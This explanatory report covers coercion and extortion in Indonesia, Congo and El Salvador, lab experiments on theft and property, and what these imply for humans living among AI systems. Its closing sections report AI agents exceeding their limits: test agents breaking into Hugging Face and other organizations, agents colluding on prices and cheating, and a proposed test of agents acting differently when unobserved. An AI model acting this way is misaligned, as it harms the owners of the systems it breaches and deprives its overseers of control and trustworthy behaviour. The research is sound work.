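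At a typical checkpoint, the driver handed over between 55 cents and $1.10, or a packet or two of cigarettes, and drove on. Officers named an offense in fewer than one in 200 cases. Drivers who refused or offered too little risked a beating, a long delay or a ticket that meant days in court.

The number of checkpoints fell because a war ended. In August 2005 the Indonesian government made peace with separatist rebels after about thirty years of conflict. It then withdrew 31,690 of its 55,480 soldiers and police from Aceh, and many checkpoints there closed. The trucks also drove through the neighboring province of North Sumatra, on their way to or from Medan, and the government withdrew nobody from there. So if officers in North Sumatra began to charge more, they were probably responding to the closures in Aceh.

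How they responded would reveal who set the charges. Imagine a route with 40 checkpoints that take $1 each, and a government that closes half of them:

| Who sets the charges | Each remaining checkpoint takes | The whole trip costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because officers follow a customary rate | $1 | $20 |
| Each checkpoint for itself | Between $1 and $2 | Between $20 and $40 |
| One boss for the whole road | $2 | $40 |

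A single boss who controlled every checkpoint would already have been charging drivers the total that brought him the most money, so if some checkpoints closed, he would collect the same total at the rest.

On the route from the west-coast town of Meulaboh, the number of stops in Aceh fell from more than 40 to about 15 per trip. For every 1 percent fall in the number of checkpoints on the route, the average payment per checkpoint in North Sumatra rose by about 0.55 percent. At that rate, a driver in the example would pay $1.46 at each remaining checkpoint and $29 for the trip, which is consistent with officers setting their own charges.

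Other versions of the estimate went up to 0.81. One method used the route from Banda Aceh, where few checkpoints were left to close, to remove changes that affected both roads. With that method, the researchers could no longer tell whether checkpoints set their charges separately or a single boss set them. But within Aceh, the total cost of crossing a district fell as its checkpoints closed. If one commander had set the total for each district, that total wouldn't have changed.

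Truckers therefore gained a lot from having fewer takers, though they would have gained more if the remaining takers hadn't raised their charges. Drivers reported about 90 checkpoints on a trip before the withdrawal, and there were about 18 afterwards. Olken and Barron calculate that this 80 percent cut reduced payments at checkpoints by about 51 percent. If drivers exaggerated the number of checkpoints as they exaggerated their bribes, the true cut in checkpoints was smaller. Olken and Barron put the saving at about $1.58 million a year. It led to only about 1.2 percent more trips, based on an estimate of how truckers in Pakistan respond to fuel prices.

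It is less clear that a single taker would have charged less, because no single taker ever controlled the road. The simple theory also overstates the harm. It implies that dozens of officers ignoring each other would raise total payments nearly high enough to stop the trucks from running, but the trucks kept running, and the payments made up 13 percent of their costs. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may have limited their demands because they feared a political backlash in which they could all lose their jobs.

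They also found, in a small pilot survey between Jakarta and Bandung, that drivers paid little at checkpoints and instead made regular monthly payments to police officials and affiliated criminal groups. Officials there may have centralized their collection to avoid undercutting each other's income. If so, prosecuting the people at the top could make things worse for drivers, because the officers on the road might start setting their own charges.

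### Taking more from those who can't turn back

A taker's position along the road also affected how much they could charge. A driver who has already paid most of the takers has more left to lose, so the next one can ask for more. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose a load is worth 100 at its destination, and two officers can each get a tenth of whatever the driver still stands to gain from arriving. The last officer gets 10, but the first gets only 9 because the driver knows that 10 of the 100 will go to the last one.

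On the Meulaboh route, payments were about 16 percent higher at the end of a trip than at the start. The surveyors rode in both directions, so the same checkpoint came early on some trips and late on others, and differences between checkpoints can't explain the increase. The Banda Aceh route showed no clear pattern. Trucks there pass through several large towns, so officers may not have known which trucks were close to unloading.

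Officers also charged drivers according to what they could probably pay. Drivers of trucks more than about 12 years old paid less, as did drivers carrying cheap cargo. An officer with a visible gun got about 17 percent more, and each extra officer at a checkpoint added about 5 percent to the payment.

At one weigh station, a criminal organization sold drivers a coupon. Drivers who bought it paid about $22 in total, however overweight their trucks were, while those without it paid a fee that rose with every extra ton. Mobile phone companies offer a similar choice between a flat rate and paying by use, also because customers sort themselves by how much they want the service. The coupon also encouraged drivers to overload their trucks, which damages the road for everyone.

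The gangs in El Salvador also charged more for deliveries to shops that looked prosperous, but they rarely looked inside the trucks. In both countries the takers relied on clues such as the age of a truck or the look of a shop. An AI system with access to its victims' bank records could come much closer to charging the most each would pay.

### Coltan, gold and the groups that settled

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) followed coercers as they decided whether to settle down, which neither of the other two studies did. It covers eastern Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas and more than a hundred armed groups operated. There were no official statistics, so surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages. Local elders and other people who knew the mines helped them reconstruct who had controlled the village and its mines in every year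 from 1995 to 2013. The record depends on memory, and Sánchez de la Sierra found the local prices that people recalled too unreliable to use, so he used American prices, which armed groups in Congo could hardly have influenced.

Two price rises let him compare minerals. In 2000 buyers rushed to get coltan, an ore needed for Sony's forthcoming PlayStation 2, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. The price of gold rose more slowly, mostly after 2006, and by 2012 it was up to six times as high as before.

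As the coltan boom began in 2000, the share of coltan municipalities that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities. But many of the armed groups then stayed, took control of the mines, kept other armed men away and collected a share of the ore as it left. Most of this happened near airstrips, because traders flew the coltan out and ore that couldn't reach a plane was worth little.

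When gold became valuable, armed groups didn't settle at the mines, because a tax on gold there would have brought in almost nothing. A gold miner finds between a tenth of a gram and ten grams, which is easy to hide, and some miners swallow it. Coltan is easier to tax. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so a guard on the path can see every load.

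The groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent their money. They sold permits to work in the mines, and they taxed food markets and sometimes every adult. These taxes are harder to collect, so the groups set up tax offices. By contrast, when the price of coltan rose, groups that controlled villages near coltan mines closed their tax offices there, presumably because the ore was easier to tax.

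Leeson's African villagers kept wealth from raiders by leaving rubber in the forest until a trader had paid for it. The Congolese gold miners hid their output just as well, but the armed groups found other things to tax, such as food, work and living in the village. Sánchez de la Sierra mainly recorded whether a group levied each tax, not how much it took, so it isn't clear whether gold miners kept more than coltan miners. People living among AI systems might find it harder to hide anything, since much of what they earn and spend leaves an electronic record.

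### Which settled groups left people better off

Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by cattle purchases, weddings in the village and the number of people who moved there, which households could remember reliably. Villages did better under a settled local militia, or under Congolese army soldiers running an illegal racket, than with no settled group. They did no better under groups that represented outside interests, most of them tied to Rwanda.

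Groups may have chosen villages that were already getting richer, so he also used a peace agreement that made some groups leave around 2003. He found the same pattern, in which villages that had been under militias lost something when the militias left, but those that had been under the main outside group did not.

He attributes the difference to the groups' aims. In his model, a group that cares partly about the population taxes it more gently. About 93 percent of village militia members shared the village chief's ethnicity, compared with less than a fifth of members in the outside groups. The outside groups also carried out 60 percent of the attacks on villages. These findings only partly support Olson's claim that a selfish ruler who stays is better than anarchy. Settling was enough to make a group collect taxes and post guards, but villagers seem to have gained only where the group had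 another reason to treat them well, or at least answered loosely to a government.

### When a settled group had to leave

Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2021), in *On the Ends of the State*, used the same survey to test Olson's other claim, that a ruler restrains itself only while it expects to stay. They studied the FDLR, a group formed by former Rwandan soldiers and militiamen who had carried out the 1994 genocide. It was among the most brutal groups in Congo and had weak ties to the local people. Yet in the Chiefdom of Basile, it rarely raided the villages it controlled. It ran courts and tax offices there, and in 2007 and 2008 it collected about $500 a year per village from a household tax, compared with about $83 from pillage.

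In 2009 a force of 30,000 Congolese and United Nations soldiers drove the group out of most of these villages and into a nearby forest, but couldn't defeat it or fully protect the villages. The group could no longer collect regular taxes, but it could still return for half-hour raids at night. Its pillaging of the villages it had ruled increased by 350 percent, while its pillaging elsewhere didn't change. A former member of an armed group told the researchers that groups that don't hold a village for long "know they are not secure, thus there is nothing to save."

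From their records of who carried out each attack and why, the researchers concluded that the raids were neither revenge nor a side effect of the fighting with the army. The result is close to what Thompson's formula predicts when a system's effective discount factor drops. Here, a well-meant attack on the coercer caused the drop.

Still, the villagers hadn't had good protection before 2009. People in only 22 percent of the FDLR's villages thought anyone was providing effective security, compared with 38 percent elsewhere. These villages were also unusually remote, and none had a road, which may be why the group felt safe enough to tax there.

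### Payments and violence side by side

Payments and violence often moved in opposite directions, so it helps to keep them apart:

| Structure | Where | What victims paid | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate territories at war | Contested parts of El Salvador before the 2016 pact | Less than they would have paid under a truce | Very high, mostly because of the two gangs |
| Separate territories at peace | The same places after the pact | 20 to 25 percent more | Homicides nearly halved nationwide, but more threats |
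| Several takers on one victim | Trucks on the roads to and from Aceh | About $40 a trip, and less at checkpoints as they closed | Occasional beatings, with most payments routine |
| One settled taker | Basile before 2009 | About $500 a year per village in household tax, plus other taxes | Few raids by the group that ruled |
| A former ruler that can only raid | Basile after 2009 | Whatever the group could carry off | Pillage up by 350 percent |

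The rows come from very different countries, so the useful comparisons are within a country, before and after a change. El Salvador supports Thompson on payments and Olson on violence. Aceh fits Olson's view that victims do worse when several coercers take from them than when few do. The last two rows support Olson's point about security, which concerns how long a coercer expects to stay more than how many coercers there are.

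Whether El Salvador's truce was good for the gangs' victims depends on how one values a life against money. Brown and colleagues made a rough calculation, using standard estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and found that the cost of the extra extortion cancels out a large part of the benefit from fewer homicides, and possibly all of it. The calculation leaves out the possibility that peace made the gangs richer and harder to remove later. The truce also helped and hurt partly different people. Someone who lived on the boundary between two gangs became much safer, while a diabetic in a quiet neighborhood mainly paid more for medicine.

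None of the four studies observed victims who could easily switch from one coercer to another, an ability Thompson's argument relies on. But Brown and colleagues write that gang violence and extortion have driven millions of refugees out of El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras toward richer countries, where a government protects them from gangs. If AI systems were stronger than every government, people would have no such refuge and would have to choose among the AI systems.

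The closest thing to undercutting in this evidence is the tax rate set by the NDC-R, a Congolese armed group that Sánchez de la Sierra describes. In 2017 the group controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It counted the population of each village, sold mining permits, punished theft and charged businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it set to compete with the Congolese state's. Presumably some traders there could choose which of the two to pay, and the group wanted to attract them.

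## What people and AI agents do when theft is possible

Economists have built small laboratory economies to see what happens when victims can leave one coercer for another. People in them can trade, steal and defend themselves, and nobody enforces ownership.

### Castles that compete for people

In *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, Rogers, Smith and Wilson had groups of 12 students play a 33-minute game for real money. Four students in each group, the winners of a short tournament, played "castles", and the other eight played "people". A person produced 10 cents every five seconds, but only at a castle that invested 2 cents in them.

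A castle could capture people and take part of their output by force, which wasted much of it. The most a castle could take from a captive's 10 cents of output was 4 cents, which left the captive 0.9 cents and destroyed 5.1. A castle could also set a captive free. None of a free person's output was wasted, and free people decided how much to hand over and could move to another castle. Both sides therefore gained from any deal that gave the castle more than 4 cents and the person more than 0.9.

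Castles could also fight each other. For 24 cents, a castle could fire a cannonball that freed everyone at a rival's castle. A castle could also put up a shield, which cut each person's chance of being freed to 50%, for 2 cents every five seconds.

In five sessions each castle had room for three people, and in five others it had room for only one:

| | Room for three | Room for one |
|---|---|---|
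| Places for the eight people | 12 | 4 |
| Share of output that free people kept (second half) | 63% | 28% |
| Cannonballs per session | 27 | 2 |
| Potential earnings lost to fighting between castles | 12% | 1% |
| Earnings achieved, as a share of the potential | 72% | 91% |

Henry Thompson's claim about exit largely held up here. When castles had places to fill, they bid for people, and many castles accepted less than the 4 cents they could have taken by force. One person told a castle that she was already keeping 7 cents of every 10 elsewhere and asked whether it would let her keep 8. When places were scarce, people bid against each other. One man agreed to keep 30 percent, but soon asked for 40 and approached another castle. His castle threw him out and took in someone who agreed to keep 30.

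The table understates the difference because half of the people in the crowded sessions were earning nothing at any given moment. With them included, average earnings per person were roughly 5.5 cents every five seconds when castles had room for three people and 1.4 cents when castles had room for one.

Olson's side was right about violence. The castles that competed for people spent about $18 a session on cannonballs and shields, and they didn't fight less as the session went on. They also used more force on people, who were captives for 32 percent of the time in the roomy sessions, compared with about 18 percent of the time that anyone was working in the crowded ones. A castle with a single place could throw out a person who refused to share, while a castle that could lose people to a rival had a reason to hold them captive.

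Both kinds of session had four castles, so the number of coercers can't explain why people did so much better in one kind. The sessions differed in how many people the castles could use. Humans living among several AI systems might likewise gain little from having many systems to choose from if the systems together needed only a few humans.

The castles never colluded, although the software gave them private channels to talk in. Tyler Cowen had argued in 1992 that rival protectors would form a cartel, and Rogers and colleagues expected the castles to at least try. Other experiments have found collusion difficult even among three people. The gangs of El Salvador did collude, but years of war had given them a reason to.

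The rules favored the people in some ways. A castle earned nothing without them, could never eliminate another castle, and couldn't take money that anyone had already earned. The people's position was therefore close to that of the Canadian trappers, whom the fur companies needed, and much less like that of a landowner whose field a machine could work.

### Stealing from a stranger

Bruner and Oxoby (2008), in *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?*, studied a harsher setting, in which people had nothing to trade and couldn't talk. At the University of Calgary, 58 participants played 20 rounds, each time against a randomly chosen stranger. In every round, each player divided 10 laboratory dollars between keeping, investing, guarding their own investment and seizing the other player's. Invested money grew threefold or fivefold, but it was also the only money the other player could seize.

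A player who spent x on guarding, against an opponent who spent z on seizing, kept the fraction

πx/(πx + z)

of their own investment. Here π is the strength of defense, meaning how many dollars of seizing it takes to match a dollar of guarding. Bruner and Oxoby set it at either 2 or 4.

Suppose π is 2, invested money triples, and both players invest 6, spend 2 on guarding and spend 2 on seizing. Each keeps two thirds of their own 18 and takes a third of the other's 18, so each finishes with 18. If both had invested everything, each would have finished with 30. But a player who spends nothing on guarding loses the whole investment to an opponent who spends anything on seizing, so selfish players won't both invest everything.

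For selfish players, theory predicts exactly the 6, 2 and 2 of the example when π is 2, and more investment when π is 4. The table compares those predictions with what people did, averaged over the two growth rates:

| Share of the 10 dollars | π = 2, predicted | π = 2, actual | π = 4, predicted | π = 4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 60% | 50% | 70% | 59% |
| Guarding | 20% | 21% | 15% | 24% |
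| Seizing | 20% | 27% | 15% | 16% |

When defense was weak, people stole more than the theory predicted. Doubling the strength of defense cut spending on theft by more than 40 percent, and people invested nearly all of what they saved. But they didn't spend less on guarding, although they had less to guard against. Bruner and Oxoby suspect that people stay distrustful after the threat that made them so has passed.

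Even with the stronger defense, people spent about 40 percent of their money on guarding and seizing property. So technology that makes property easier to defend would help humans living among AI systems, but it looks like a poor substitute for a court.

Making investment more productive hardly affected theft. At both growth rates, the share spent on seizing was about 27 percent when defense was weak and about 16 percent when it was strong. Higher returns make investment more rewarding, but they also leave more to steal. This is consistent with the earlier argument that a very productive AI system would rather work than rob, because that argument applies only when one side is more productive than the other, and here the two players always had the same return.

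### Turning theft into trade

People often do better when they can talk and will meet again. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010) reports an experiment in which eight people each produced two goods, red and blue. They could all become richer by specializing and trading, but they had to discover this themselves. In an earlier version, the software protected everyone's goods. This experiment removed that protection, so anyone could take anyone else's goods at no cost.

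Although no outside authority punished thieves, some groups came to respect property and others didn't. The successful groups organized themselves, saw what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would be better off without theft, and then acted in ways that made the promise believable.

The researchers also gave some groups ways to protect their goods privately, and on average those groups did worse. This is surprising because stronger defense helped in Bruner and Oxoby's experiment. One possible explanation is that people who can protect their own goods put less effort into agreeing not to steal. The Calgary players had no chance to reach an agreement, so better defense could not reduce their efforts to make one.

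In a follow-up study, *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, Kimbrough (2010) reports that people in five of six sessions invented a custom of "mutual taking". Each let the other take goods in return, so they used the tool for theft to trade, and exchange displaced stealing.

Kimbrough had first tried to predict these sessions with simple software agents. He tuned the agents to behave as people had when the software protected property, then let the agents steal. Their behavior didn't match what people did next, because people invented a custom of mutual taking that the agents lacked. Once he made this custom available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like people.

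The failed prediction matters for AI because nearly everything we know about today's AI agents comes from settings where somebody owns the computers and can switch them off. Kimbrough's agents matched human behavior well when property was protected and badly when it wasn't, and there is no obvious reason why AI agents' behavior under human supervision should be a better guide to their behavior without it. His result does show that agents built on reciprocity and trial and error can keep a convention going without human minds, although people had to think of the convention first.

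Two further experiments point the same way:

- Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, let people give resources, try to take them, or resist, while each person's supply rose and fell at different times. Many began by taking. Over time they moved to giving and getting back, which the instructions hadn't suggested.
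- Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues (2016), in *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma*, compared groups that could send each other free-form messages with groups that couldn't. With messages, most people put far less into theft, and most groups wasted much less.

In *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson ran an experiment with three villages that needed a good available only from abroad. People whose villages had a history of unenforced property rights found it harder to build the relationships that long-distance trade required. This fits Guive Assadi's hope that AI systems that start out under human property law will keep the habits they form under it. It also means the effects of starting without enforced property rights could be hard to undo.

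Not every experiment finds that property rights matter much. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) tested whether people need secure property to reach an efficient bargain, and found only a limited effect. But an efficient bargain can leave one party with very little, as in the model of the jungle, where the strong take what they want. Humans would worry more about being left with very little than about efficiency.

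Kimbrough's groups had only eight members, which is another reason for caution. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009), a mainly theoretical paper, describes the California gold rush. In 1848 property in the goldfields had no legal foundation, so the miners held meetings, voted on the size of claims and helped each other keep claim jumpers away. After some 40,000 more people arrived in 1849, miners had more reason to leave the policing to others, protecting a claim became expensive, and the system eventually collapsed.

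People in a laboratory also bring rules they have learned over a lifetime. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, argues that property rests on a shared sense of what is right. On his account, people weigh costs and benefits only against this background, and a rule against theft works when the people who live by it see the same acts as wrong.

If Wilson is right, these experiments partly measure human morality. We could then learn little from them about AI systems unless the systems had picked up a similar sense of right from their training. Even that might not help humans if the systems didn't count taking from a human as wrong. Kimbrough's software agents are some evidence against Wilson's view, because they kept to mutual taking without any morality, but they were copying a custom that people had already worked out.

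### What AI agents have done

There is far less evidence about AI agents. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (September 2025), Hadfield and Koh found few tests of how agents behave with one another, and not enough evidence even about how single agents behave. They also point out that small differences between AI agents and people can grow large once many agents respond to each other.

*Artificial Leviathan* (2024), by Gordon Dai and colleagues, is an early simulation in which language-model agents could farm, trade with each other or rob each other. The agents fought at first, but later they agreed to obey one of the agents, and the simulated society became peaceful.

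This is the story Thomas Hobbes told in 1651. His book and many summaries of it are presumably in the models' training data, so the agents may be acting out a familiar plot rather than responding to incentives. Hadfield and Koh raise the same problem about economics, since the models that sometimes behave like textbook consumers learned partly from economics textbooks. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's. In one set of strategic tests, the best of them scored only a third better than guessing.

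There is more evidence on collusion, and it is less encouraging than the castles' behavior. Researchers have repeatedly found that separately run pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence from German gas stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017.

One explanation is that the algorithms stop experimenting too early. An algorithm that tries a low price, happens to do badly, and never tries it again will not discover that undercutting is profitable. In some simulations, forcing the algorithms to keep experimenting brought prices back toward the competitive level.

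This kind of collusion does not require a secret meeting. In 2026, Andon Labs ran simulations in which AI models managed competing vending-machine businesses, and saw the agents fix prices and cheat. If rival AI systems drifted in the same way toward a common rate of extortion, humans could lose the benefit that people in the roomy castle sessions got from competition, which lasted only because the castles kept undercutting each other.

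AI agents may also have ways to cooperate that people lack. Hadfield and Koh discuss theoretical work in which agents that can read each other's source code are able to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma they play only once, because each can make its cooperation depend on what the other's code will do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to leave humans out of this kind of deal.

### Break-ins during tests

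The most direct evidence on whether AI agents respect ownership comes from accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. A brief independent investigation published in August by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. It also found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

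METR concluded that the agents seemed to aim mainly to understand how the test would score them, more than to steal the answers. They were trying to do well on a task that people had set, not to gather wealth or territory, and the fact that someone else owned the computers didn't stop them.

In another case, reported by the Anadolu Agency in July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly.

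This gives some support to one point made by people who expect AI systems to take rather than buy, which is that an agent can ignore property rights without wanting conquest. Any goal can lead it to do so if the goal requires something that belongs to someone else and is easy to take. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, force took little effort, and the agents had no trade with Hugging Face to lose.

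The incident also bears on Assadi's argument, which assumes that AI systems can't easily cooperate in a robbery. Hundreds of agents cooperated in this one, through a channel they weren't supposed to have. About 500 didn't join, though staying out falls well short of defending the victim. But all the agents came from one developer, so their behavior isn't evidence about how rival systems would treat each other's victims.

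None of these AI agents was the kind of independent rival this report is about, because their developers trained them, owned the computers and could stop them, as OpenAI did. An agent's behavior in a simulated market may reflect its training more than what would be profitable there, and training can have odd side effects. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers had trained only to write insecure code, but that also advised a user with marital problems to consider hiring an assassin. An agent that steals simulated money also loses nothing real if others stop trusting it.

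### A better experiment

A good place to start would be to run the castle experiment with AI agents from several developers playing the castles and paid human volunteers playing the people. The agents' earnings would have to buy something that affected their later success, such as computing time in the rest of the experiment, so that they had a reason to take the future into account.

The researchers could then vary how useful the humans were. In Rogers and colleagues' sessions, each castle could use one person or three. In some new sessions, a castle would do better with a machine in the person's place. Thompson's argument implies that the castles would treat people well as long as they had places to fill. The pessimists expect the good treatment to end around when the machine becomes the better choice, however many castles there are.

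Assadi's argument is about what happens after that point, so the experiment should also let people own things they didn't produce during the session. Some accounts would belong to humans and others to AI agents, and any agent strong enough could raid either kind. Researchers could then compare how often agents cut their own investment after watching a raid on a human account and after watching a raid on another agent's account. That would give a rough estimate of the chance of alarm. In the property game, robbing the humans was profitable only if that chance was below about one in ten.

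Agents that suspected a test might behave better, so it would help to run some sessions in which they had good reason to believe nobody could trace a theft. If raids became much more common in those sessions, that would mean the agents had been responding to human supervision rather than following a rule of their own.
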